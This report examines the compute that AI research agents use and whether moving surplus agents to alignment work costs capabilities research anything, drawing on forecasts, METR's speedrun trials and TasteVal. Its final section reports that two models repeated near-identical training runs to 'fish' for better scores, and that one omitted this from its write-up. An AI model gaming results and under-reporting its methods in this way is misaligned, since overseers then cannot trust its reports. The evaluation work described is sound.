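# The compute cost of running AI research agents, and whether moving them to safety work is free

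## What a research agent uses, and why a surplus one can look free

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their own models to do part of their research. A research agent is an AI model that carries out the many steps of a research task using tools, such as a code editor and a command line, with limited direction from people. It runs on accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs and TPUs) that train and run AI models. Accelerators are expensive and scarce, and one running an agent could instead be used to train a model, test an idea or respond to a customer's request.

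Capabilities research aims to make models more able, or cheaper to train and run. Alignment research, the main part of safety research, aims to make models reliably do what they should. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes the danger that AI labour speeds up capabilities research enormously while making the new systems safe still depends on slow, scarce humans. Moving agents to alignment research is an obvious remedy. Some people think this could barely slow capabilities research, because it will have more agents than it can use. Whether they are right depends on what resources an agent uses and what else the same chips could be doing.

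### An agent's working day

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It divides AI research into scientists' tasks and engineers' tasks. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide how much compute each project gets. Engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, look for bugs and collect data. So far, AI systems have been most useful for engineering tasks, especially coding.

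Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a new way of ordering the training data makes a small language model learn faster. The agent reads the existing code and the notes from earlier runs, makes its changes, and submits two training runs to the accelerator queue, one with the new ordering and one without. Then it waits, perhaps for hours. One run crashes halfway, so the agent fixes the bug and resubmits the run. When both runs finish, it compares the results, writes a summary and proposes a follow-up. The researcher may have several agents doing this at once, and agents can also work as a team. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a trial in which nine agents worked in parallel on a safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings on a common forum.

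A day like this uses agent inference, experiment compute and checking. Agent inference is the compute that runs the agent itself as it reads, reasons and writes. A language model handles text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and each token it writes takes another pass through the model. Experiment compute is what the training runs and tests use once the agent has launched them. To check the work, a person can read the agent's code and conclusions, which takes hours that senior researchers do not have. A second model can grade the work instead, which takes more inference. Toner and colleagues write that developers already use models as judges on a massive scale, to filter training data and grade solutions. Someone can also run the experiment again, which takes more experiment compute.

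The agent's use of these things varies through the day. While it waits for a training run, it writes no tokens and so uses almost no compute, although the developer may be holding accelerators ready for it. Because the agent is software, leaving it idle can waste only that standby capacity.

### Why the same chips can do all of it

Developers usually distinguish three kinds of compute. Training compute is used for the large runs that produce the models they release. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, whether for a customer or a research agent. Experiment compute is used to try out ideas, mostly through training runs much smaller than the final one and tests of the resulting models. The broader term "research compute" covers everything a developer uses for research and development rather than for serving customers, including the compute for running agents and their experiments.

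All of this is basically the same arithmetic. Training runs data through a model, measures how wrong the output was, and adjusts the model's parameters, while inference does only the first step. The same GPU can switch between them with a change of software. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* therefore treats research, training and inference as uses of one stock when it estimates how much of the world's AI compute OpenAI uses. To add up chips of different makes and ages, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator.

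Compute can't always be switched easily between agents and other uses. A large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them, while an agent can run on a handful, and some chips suit inference much better than training. Budgets can also limit switching. The newsletter ChinaTalk raised the possibility that companies run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader objected that compute doesn't move so freely between serving customers and research, because each research team has a budget fixed in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips busy close to 100 percent of the time. If so, compute moves easily within a research budget but much less easily into or out of it. The dispute over surplus agents is mostly about agents and experiments, which may well share the same budget.

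### The surplus argument

A surplus agent is one whose extra work adds little or nothing to capabilities, because something else is the bottleneck. The something else is usually experiment compute. The argument for moving such agents goes in four steps:

1. Capabilities research moves forward through experiments, and a developer has only so much compute to run them on.
2. Past a certain number of agents, ideas and code pile up faster than the chips can test them, so additional agents wait.
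3. A waiting agent adds little to capabilities.
4. Alignment research has useful work that needs few experiments, so the waiting agent can do that instead, and capabilities lose little.

Commenters argued much of this case in April 2025 under *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. One argued that, compared with capabilities research, safety research is currently limited more by labour than by compute, and that people or agents could in principle do a large fraction of it as pure theory, without experiments. If so, a large increase in AI labour would help safety more than capabilities, even if a company kept giving safety the same small share of its resources.

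Step 3 is true only up to a point. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about what would happen if AI labour became abundant. They expected the time experiments take to keep limiting progress, but thought the extra labour could get considerably more out of the same compute by catching subtle bugs before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early, and finding ways to test ideas on smaller models. An agent at the back of the queue can always check the work of the agents in front, so its contribution may never reach zero, though it shrinks as the queue grows.

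Step 4 is also doubtful. In the same LessWrong discussion, another commenter pointed to Anthropic's interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model represents from its internal activity. The Anthropic team had written that finding every feature one of its models represents would probably take far more compute than training the model had. Alignment research of this kind depends on experiments as much as any capabilities research does. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and disputes that more capable AI would by itself make alignment research productive. If that is correct, a developer might reassign many agents without giving up much and still make little progress on alignment.

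### The objection, with numbers

Even if all four steps hold, the developer can switch off a waiting agent and give its accelerators to experiments. Experiments were already the scarce resource, so the extra chips would help capabilities research there. A surplus agent's accelerators therefore have an opportunity cost, which is the value of their best alternative use, even when the agent is achieving nothing.

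Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 to run agents and 90 to run experiments. If 5 units of agents would be enough to design, launch and analyse all the experiments, and any more agents would add nothing, then the other 5 units are surplus.

If the developer moves that surplus to alignment research instead of leaving it idle, capabilities research loses nothing, because it still has 5 units of agents and 90 of experiments.

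But a developer who cared only about capabilities would use all the compute and keep the ratio of agents to experiments at 5 to 90, or 1 to 18. That would put about 5.3 units into agents and 94.7 into experiments, so nearly all of the surplus would go to experiments and the rest to the agents that manage them.

| Arrangement | Agents on capabilities | Agents on safety | Idle | Capabilities experiments |
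|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus left idle | 5 | 0 | 5 | 90 |
| Surplus moved to safety | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90 |
| Best split for capabilities | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 94.7 |

Compared with the best split, the move to safety gives up about 5 percent more experiments. Both answers are correct, because whether the move is free depends on what it is compared with.

The reassigned agents may also need experiments of their own. If their new work resembled the old, five units of agents could use another 90 units of experiments. Giving them a tenth of that, 9 units, would cut capabilities experiments from 90 to 81, which is fewer than if the surplus agents had been left idle. This is a much larger transfer than moving only the agents' labour and the modest compute that runs them, and the surplus argument gives no reason to think it is free.

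The example also assumes that agents and experiments work only in fixed proportion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can substitute for compute more easily in AI research than economists have found inputs can substitute for each other in other fields. To the extent that this is right, the 5 "surplus" units were of some use where they were, so moving them slows capabilities research a little under either comparison, and switching them off is less attractive. Finding the best split then requires a formula, which this report introduces with the dispute over Anthropic's research productivity.

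### Three things people mean by "free"

People who call an agent free sometimes mean that it earns no wage. That is true, but the accelerators, electricity and buildings still cost money. Outsiders often estimate the cost of an agent's work from the API price, which is what an outside customer pays per unit of text processed. This price includes the developer's margin, so it is normally higher than what the developer spends to run the agent. But if customers are queuing for the model, the API price is roughly what the developer forgoes by keeping the chips for its own agents.

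More often they mean that no useful capabilities work is lost, which is the claim in step 3. That claim is about the agent's labour, and it can be true even when the accelerators the agent runs on would be very valuable elsewhere.

The most demanding meaning of "free" is that the chips have no other use. That requires that either the chips can't run experiments or nobody has an experiment worth running, and that customers don't want the chips either. This could be true briefly, for example when inference chips are idle overnight and nobody can change the budget before morning, but it seems unlikely to last. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so there are many other users, and a developer with chips it could not use could rent fewer.

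Even the scarcity of experiments is partly a developer's choice. In the January 2025 argument described below, Nathan Helm-Burger, a commenter with a background in neuroscience, guessed that a typical developer put 63 percent of its compute into training, 33 percent into inference and 4 percent into experiments. If those guesses are right, a company that stopped its large training runs could have about sixteen times as much compute for experiments. Postponing a training run could therefore ease the bottleneck and change how many agents count as surplus.

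### The exchange of January 2025

The two sides had already debated this on LessWrong, before agents were doing much research. In the comments on Steve Newman's post *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, about how to tell whether very powerful AI was close, Thane Ruthenis argued that machine learning research was limited by compute rather than engineers' time. He expected that the leading companies' chips were already running experiments around the clock. AI engineers would therefore be at a disadvantage to human engineers, because running them would use some of the limited compute available for experiments. He suggested that it might be cheaper to leave that thinking to humans.

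Ruthenis's evidence for the fully used budget was indirect. He cited the trouble that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on aligning future systems more capable than people, had in getting compute. That trouble is equally consistent with OpenAI having no compute to spare and with it preferring to use its compute on something else. He also reasoned that if engineering labour had been the constraint, these very rich companies would have hired more engineers. He doubted that AI could do much of the harder engineering, but that doubt has not held up. By August 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), the median researcher there, ranked by agent use, was working with agents every day. His point about compute still holds, and it matters more as a developer runs more agents.

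Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who later co-wrote *When AI Builds AI*, accepted that the compute agents use comes directly out of experiments. He replied that salaries do too, because a company could spend that money on chips. But he disputed how much compute the agents would take. He imagined one person managing 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model from Anthropic, each writing 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time and waiting on experiments for the rest. At the API price of $15 per million tokens written, they would cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to one employee's salary. He left out the cost of the text the agents would read, reasoning that reading is much cheaper per token.

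Another commenter calculated that if the company spent an equal $400,000 on chips for experiments, each of the 50 agents would have $8,000 a year, or $1.22 for every hour it spent waiting, which was about the price of renting one H100. The commenter wondered whether many unreliable researchers with one good chip each would get more out of the hardware than a few excellent ones with tens of thousands of chips.

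Greenblatt thought that by the time agents were good enough to matter, a developer would probably be spending at least five times as much on experiments as on inference. The ratio could be far higher if the agents did not need to reason at great length over every step. He noted that a researcher with 2,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each would use $35 million worth of compute in a year.

If experiments use five times as much compute as agents, switching off every agent in the company would add at most a fifth to experiment compute and leave only human staff to run the experiments. At the ratio in Greenblatt's last illustration, more than eighty to one, it would add little more than 1 percent. So Ruthenis can be right that agents take compute from experiments even if the amount is small. Neither man had figures from inside a developer, and the ratio is likely to vary a lot with the work. When an agent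 tunes a large training run, most of its compute budget goes to the run, whereas an agent writing a proof uses the whole budget for its own reasoning.

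## The AI 2027 forecast: 6 percent of a developer's compute for research agents

In April 2025, three months after Ruthenis and Greenblatt's exchange, the research group AI Futures Project published a fuller estimate of how a developer might divide its chips between agents and experiments. The estimate accompanied AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional leading developer. According to AI 2027's *Research* page, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants by 2027, and a supplement on compute explains where that number comes from.

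That supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), estimates how OpenAI used its compute in 2024 and projects the split for a leading developer through 2027. Dean calls the split "a best guess not an informed forecast", but is somewhat more confident about the later estimate of how many agents a given amount of compute can run. The 2027 figures assume that AI improves as quickly as it does in the scenario.

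### Where the compute goes

| Share of the developer's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Research agents | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

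Early and late 2027 mean the first and last quarters of the year. Research agents take 1 percent of compute in 2024. Dean checked this figure by assuming that a thousand employees each use about 16 minutes of model output a day. The agents' share reaches 6 percent in early 2027 and stays there. The share for experiments rises from 4 percent, the same as Helm-Burger's guess, to 35 percent.

The developer takes the extra compute for experiments from training runs and from serving customers. Dean expects it to do no large pre-training runs (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) in 2027 and to delay releasing its best models. The developer's total compute also grows sixtyfold, from an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 15 million in late 2027. Compute for experiments therefore grows from about 10,000 H100-equivalents to more than 5 million.

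Greenblatt had expected experiments to use at least five times as much compute as agents by the time agents mattered. In Dean's table, the ratio is only 1.5 in 2026 and 2.3 in early 2027, and it doesn't pass five until the end of 2027. If the developer switched off all its agents and used their chips for experiments, it would have two thirds more experiment compute in 2026 but only 17 percent more in late 2027. On these numbers, Ruthenis's worry about agents crowding out experiments is serious at first but becomes less so as the experiment budget grows.

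### Why the share stops at 6 percent

Dean expects the developer to want far more agents as they improve, but holds their share of compute at 6 percent because of "the abundance of research labour and lack of experiment compute this would cause". As more research labour is automated, experiments become the bottleneck, so the developer puts its additional compute into experiments.

This is the premise of the surplus argument, but Dean uses it to explain why the developer would avoid having a surplus. If a developer stops adding agents when experiments become scarce, the agents it has are still useful for capabilities research, so moving some of them to alignment would slow that research. The developer would have surplus agents only if it had misjudged the balance between agents and experiments, or if experiments became scarcer after it had set the budget.

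Dean chose 6 percent by judgement rather than by calculating the best split, and the argument for it would support 4 or 10 percent about as well. Dean keeps the share fixed through 2027, while the share for experiments rises 2.5-fold and the agents in the scenario go from superhuman coders to superintelligence. Better agents could each manage more experiments, but Dean does not work out how many.

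### From a share of compute to a number of agents

To work out how many agents 6 percent of the compute can run, Dean uses memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move from its memory to its processors each second. For each token the model writes, the chip has to load the model's parameters and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. This loading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so bandwidth limits how fast the model can write.

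Dean assumes that by 2027 the developer has its own inference chip, with the processing power of 100 H100s and the bandwidth of 200. In early 2027, 4,000 of these chips would then supply the agents' 400,000 H100-equivalents of compute.

Many agents can share one set of parameters in memory, which saves a lot of loading. Dean's example is a model with 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 terabytes. A chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory has room for the model and the KV caches of about 440 copies of the agent, each working with 20,000 tokens of text. The chip reads about 16 terabytes to generate one more token for every copy. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second. A thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at this speed.

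The developer could instead spread the model over ten chips and use them to serve only ten copies. Each copy would then write 1,350 tokens a second, 30 times faster than before, but the same thousand chips would run only 1,000 copies. Total output would be about 15 times lower, because the chips would be loading the same parameters for far fewer agents.

Dean assumes the developer chooses something in between, running 300,000 copies in early 2027 at 230 tokens a second, about 20 times the speed of human thought. The arithmetic above gives the same result if the developer spreads the model over four chips and serves 300 copies from them.

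A developer can therefore partly choose how many copies it runs. With the same model and chips, a copy could use less than a quarter of an H100-equivalent at the slowest speed and 100 H100-equivalents at the fastest. A developer that moved half its agents to safety work could run the rest more slowly and use the freed compute to replace the copies it moved, but the total work done on its other research would still be lower than before.

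### What each copy uses

Dividing the forecast's compute by its number of copies gives the amount behind each agent:

| | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for agents (H100-equivalents) | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second, per copy | 230 | 430 |
| Model size (parameters) | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |
| **Agent compute per copy** | **1.3** | **1.7** |
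| Compute for experiments (H100-equivalents) | 980,000 | 5.25 million |
| **Experiment compute per copy** | **3.3** | **8.8** |

Dean rounded the compute figures for agents; exactly 6 percent would be 420,000 and 900,000 H100-equivalents. Dean's summary also gives a higher figure for the end of 2027, about 1 million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed.

Although the model shrinks to a fifth of its size, each copy uses slightly more compute in late 2027 because the developer runs it almost twice as fast. Experiment compute per copy grows much more. By late 2027, an agent has about five times as much compute for its experiments as for its own reading and writing, so when an agent is reassigned, whether its experiment compute moves with it matters more than the compute needed to run it.

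### Moving half the agents to alignment

Dean gives alignment 5 percent of the developer's internal compute in 2024 and 3 percent from 2026 on. Internal compute here means generating training data, running experiments and running agents. It makes up 47 percent of the developer's total compute in early 2027, so alignment gets about 1.4 percent of the total. Dean explains most rows of the table but gives no reasoning for the alignment row.

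If the developer moves half its research agents to alignment, the 3 percent of its compute that runs them moves too, and alignment's share rises from 1.4 to 4.4 percent. That roughly triples alignment's compute, not counting what the agents would use for experiments.

The increase in labour is much larger. If alignment had 3 percent of the agents, the same as its share of internal compute overall, it would start with 9,000 of the 300,000 copies. Adding 150,000 would give it nearly 18 times as many. But its experiment compute would stay the same, so each copy would have about 0.2 H100-equivalents for experiments instead of 3.3. That might be enough for theory, but not for work that involves training models.

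If the developer wanted the reassigned agents to have as much experiment compute as before, it would have to move half of all experiment compute too:

| Alignment's share of all compute | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| After half the agents move | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| After half the experiments move as well | 11.4% | 22.4% |

In early 2027, moving the agents alone takes 3 percent of the developer's compute, and moving them with their experiments takes 10 percent. In late 2027, moving both takes more than 20 percent.

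Even the 3 percent could otherwise go to capabilities experiments. It would increase their compute by about a fifth in early 2027, from 14 to 17 percent of the total, and by about 9 percent in late 2027, from 35 to 38 percent. The real gain might be smaller, because Dean's agents run mostly on specialised inference chips, which could be hard to use for experiments. Moving the agents would then take less away from capabilities research than these percentages suggest.

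### What the forecast leaves out

Dean's calculation assumes that every copy generates text all the time. If each did so only a quarter of the time, as in Greenblatt's example, the same chips might serve up to four times as many agents, provided the KV caches of idle agents could be stored. With four times as many agents, experiment compute per agent in early 2027 would fall from 3.3 H100-equivalents to about 0.8, and many more agents would be waiting to use it.

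The number of copies also depends on how much text each one keeps in memory. An agent working with 200,000 tokens instead of 20,000 would need a KV cache ten times as large, so a chip could hold about 44 agents instead of 440. If the developer had to replace its inference chips with ones that had the H100's ratio of bandwidth to processing power, 6 percent of its compute would come with half the bandwidth, and the agents would write roughly half as much.

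The table has no separate row for checking the agents' work. The closest row is monitoring, for which Dean assumes that a model that takes a tenth as much compute to run reads half of the text that customers and research agents send and receive. That assumption gives about 1 percent of compute in late 2027, but the table lists 4 percent, so the figure is very rough. It also leaves out repeating experiments, which could be the part of checking alignment research that takes the most compute.

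The forecast's largest omission is an estimate of how much research a given mix of agents and experiments would produce. Without one, readers can't tell whether the last 50,000 agents are nearly idle or badly needed.

### What its authors have changed since

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace overall. Compute growth was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run, but AI was speeding up research less than predicted. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent. The compute total still looks plausible. Dean projected that the leading developer would use around 10 gigawatts of power by December 2027, and Epoch AI reports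 that OpenAI expects its data centres to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts that year.

There is much less evidence about how developers divide that compute, although Anthropic has since published a percentage breakdown of its own for one week in July 2026.

A revision that matters more for surplus agents came in December 2025, when the group replaced the model it used to predict dates. The old model treated labour as the only input to better AI software, even though Dean's supplement had experiments as the bottleneck. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) added experiment compute, which alone delayed the forecast by about a year. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about another year. Together with other corrections, these changes delayed the forecast for full automation of coding by three to five years. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for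 it earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

The new model also sets compute budgets for agents, as part of its definitions of AI capability levels. An "automated coder" must be able to replace all of a developer's human coders using 5 percent of the developer's compute. A "superhuman AI researcher" must also match the developer's best researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, using another 1 percent. The coding budget is larger because people currently spend more labour on coding than on choosing experiments. The two budgets add up to Dean's 6 percent, but a developer could choose to use more or less compute for its agents.

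On LessWrong, where the same post appeared as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a commenter asked why the model didn't have developers divide their compute in the best way. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the post, replied that they had lacked the time and that he had got confused about what "best" should mean. He suggested testing the split by taking one H100-equivalent away from the agents and seeing how many the experiments would need to gain to keep research going at the same speed. The answer would be one if the split were the best possible, and he bet that in their model it wasn't one. An answer well below one would mean that the developer had too many agents and that some were nearly surplus.

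The December model gives a rough idea of how much capabilities research would slow if half the agents left. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the speedup from adding coders who work in parallel is roughly the square root of the increase in their number, so four times as many coders get the work done about twice as fast. If agents do nearly all the coding, moving half of them away would cut effective coding labour by about 29 percent. Research would slow too, but by less than that, because the compute for experiments would remain.

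Eli Lifland, another of the model's authors, pointed out that a developer with vast amounts of AI labour could also turn to capabilities research that needs less experiment compute. The model leaves out this option, which he thought might make progress faster than the model predicts. Turning to such research would also leave fewer surplus agents.

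## METR's trials on speeding up a small training run: most of the cost is experiments

Dean had to guess how much compute agents would use for experiments and how much for their own reading and writing. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published trials in which it paid for both. Its agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

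Every contestant trains a model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on eight H100s. The clock stops when the model predicts unseen web text to a fixed accuracy. Contestants may change almost anything else, including the model's design, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts its parameters during training) and the efficiency of the code. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of their ideas have spread beyond the contest, including an optimizer called Muon that many developers now use.

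### Six expensive runs

METR started six agents, each using a different model, from record 78, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model use and GPU time. It had continuous access to four nodes (servers with eight H100s each) and could run many experiments at once. Agents spent their inference budget about twice as fast as in earlier trials, where they had a single node and spent more time waiting for results.

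Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries enough variants will find some that look faster by luck. METR told the agents to confirm promising ideas with eight runs each. When an agent claimed progress, METR later ran its solution at least 40 more times.

To compare the agents with people, METR defined the expenditure horizon, the budget above which the same money buys more speed from people than from the agent. Agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then stall, while people start more slowly but keep going. METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 percent improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

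GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0 because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300, with a final improvement of about 1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8's was $3,300, with about 1.5 percent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 percent of those two models' speedup. He called most of their changes fiddling with knobs, though he admired GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code.

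The $2,500 figure is very uncertain, so METR also calculated horizons for a lower and a higher one. At the horizon, the agent and a person have achieved the same improvement, so dividing the horizon by the human cost of 1 percent gives the agent's improvement at that point:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: improvement | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
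| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Opus 4.8 found nearly all of its improvement in its first $3,300 of spending. The rest of its budget added only about a tenth of a percentage point, and GPT-5.5 gained even less after its first $2,300. Both agents stalled while they still had 32 accelerators to experiment with, contrary to the surplus argument's assumption that agents stall because they lack experiment compute. One of the human contributors had said of the contest itself that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." A developer that stopped such an agent a third of the way through would lose very little research and get back thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

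### Where the money went

Experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, since the agents always had the four nodes available and ran many experiments on them. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. At the $2 an hour per H100 that Greenblatt assumed, 32 H100s cost $7,680 over five days if they run the whole time.

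For the two people METR interviewed who had worked on the same problem, experiments were less than a tenth of the cost. They had set 25 records between them, and each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total. That is around $300 per record, compared with about $3,600 for the 24 hours of work a typical record took them. They mostly tried ideas on a single GPU and moved to a full node for the final test, although one contributor also kept his bill down by using a free GPU from Google. Experiments made up a large share of the agents' costs as much because of how METR equipped the agents as because of the problem, and a cheaper setup would lower that share.

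Even so, a developer that gives its agents plenty of chips could easily end up with a similar split. For a run that costs $10,000, it looks like this:

| Experiments' share of the cost | Experiment compute | Agent inference |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $7,000 | $3,000 |
| 90% | $9,000 | $1,000 |

Stopping the run frees both the inference and the experiment budget. If the developer instead moves the agent to alignment research that needs no experiments, capabilities research loses $1,000 to $3,000 of inference and keeps $7,000 to $9,000 for other agents' experiments. If the experiment budget moves with the agent, capabilities research loses the full $10,000. As in Dean's forecast, the loss depends much more on where the experiment budget goes than on where the agent goes. The new work may also need a different mix of inference and experiments, as it did for Anthropic's automated alignment researchers,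 described next.

These ratios of experiment cost to inference cost, from a little over 2 to 9, happen to cover both Greenblatt's guess of at least 5 and Dean's figures for 2027. But METR paid market prices for model use and GPUs, so a developer's own ratio could be higher or lower.

In one similar project, experiments cost little because they ran on chips that would otherwise have been idle. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which the AI company let agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 work on another version of the contest on its "idle compute". The agents made about 10,000 training runs, which took some 14,000 hours on H200s, a successor to the H100. At $2 an hour, that would be $28,000. If the chips really were idle, the experiments were free in the strictest sense, because their opportunity cost was close to zero. In that case,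 the main expense was the agents' models, which ran on other companies' accelerators.

### Newer models and human partners

The models METR tested were already dated when it published the results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that the trials left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and measured only agents working alone.

Prime Intellect has since tested newer models on its version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and limits contestants mainly to changing the optimizer and its settings. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models, lasting up to eight days on eight H200s each. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that the best run by Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, and the best by Fable 5 closed 82 percent. Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290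 to 3,010 in its first day and to 2,726 by the end of its nearly nine-day run. Half its progress came after the first day, so taking away its chips early would have lost much more progress than it would have with METR's agents.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested people working with agents. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how people would have done without AI.

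### Can an agent save the compute it uses?

Since most of the money can go on experiments, an agent that chose them better might pay for itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. It tested part of what researchers call research taste, namely how well someone designs experiments for a given problem and draws conclusions from them.

TasteVal has eight tasks, including selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested describes each experiment to a second agent, always Opus 4.8, which writes all the code, runs the experiment and reports back. Each attempt can use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who gave their instructions to the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard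 for comparison.

METR scores a model by its compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a certain result and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Much of that progress is in speed. Opus 5.5's final results were only 14 percent better than the best experts', measured as improvement over a weak starting solution. The models' final results have been doubling about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, half as many as the experts.

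An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. Jaffe and Sherburn priced an H100 at $2.50 an hour, so 40 hours of experiments cost $100, only about a third of the total. Inference was the larger expense because the experiments used one chip instead of 32. The experts cost $9,123 per attempt, nearly all of it salary. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted results against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than people at lower cost throughout, so METR's expenditure horizon has no definite value for those tasks.

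Agents can also spend more on inference and less on experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens before starting another experiment, unless the current one finished sooner. The model began predicting results and listing the conditions under which it would stop a run. Its compute multiplier rose by 38 percent, while the total cost of an attempt rose by 53 percent. If costs build up evenly over an attempt, it would reach the same result with 28 percent less GPU time but at about 11 percent higher cost.

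The extra thinking is poor value when experiments are cheap, but it would be better value for an agent like METR's, which spends mostly on experiments. From the costs that Jaffe and Sherburn give, it seems to have nearly doubled spending on inference. If a $10,000 run spends $8,000 on experiments and $2,000 on inference, nearly doubling the inference would raise the cost of the full run to about $11,700. But with experiments 38 percent more efficient, the agent would match the original result after spending about $8,500. The efficiency gain is uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from a 14 percent loss to more than a doubling.

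TasteVal's tasks also have a clear score that takes minutes to compute, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The multiplier also measures time on a single chip. A model that finishes twice as fast on one H100 would not necessarily do as well with half as many chips in a large cluster, where many experiments run at once and each result has less chance to inform the next experiment.

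### When the agent has to invent something

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test that Epoch AI set in October 2026. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a method for post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. The standard was a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times as much as an attempt on TasteVal. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $6,000.

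On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for that. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. According to Owen and Bye, Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models used some of their compute to make poor methods look better. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would give them a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention its own. A person therefore had to check everything, which adds to the cost of the agent's work. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a milder form of the same weakness in Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to measure how much the result varied by chance, something the strongest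 human experts did first.

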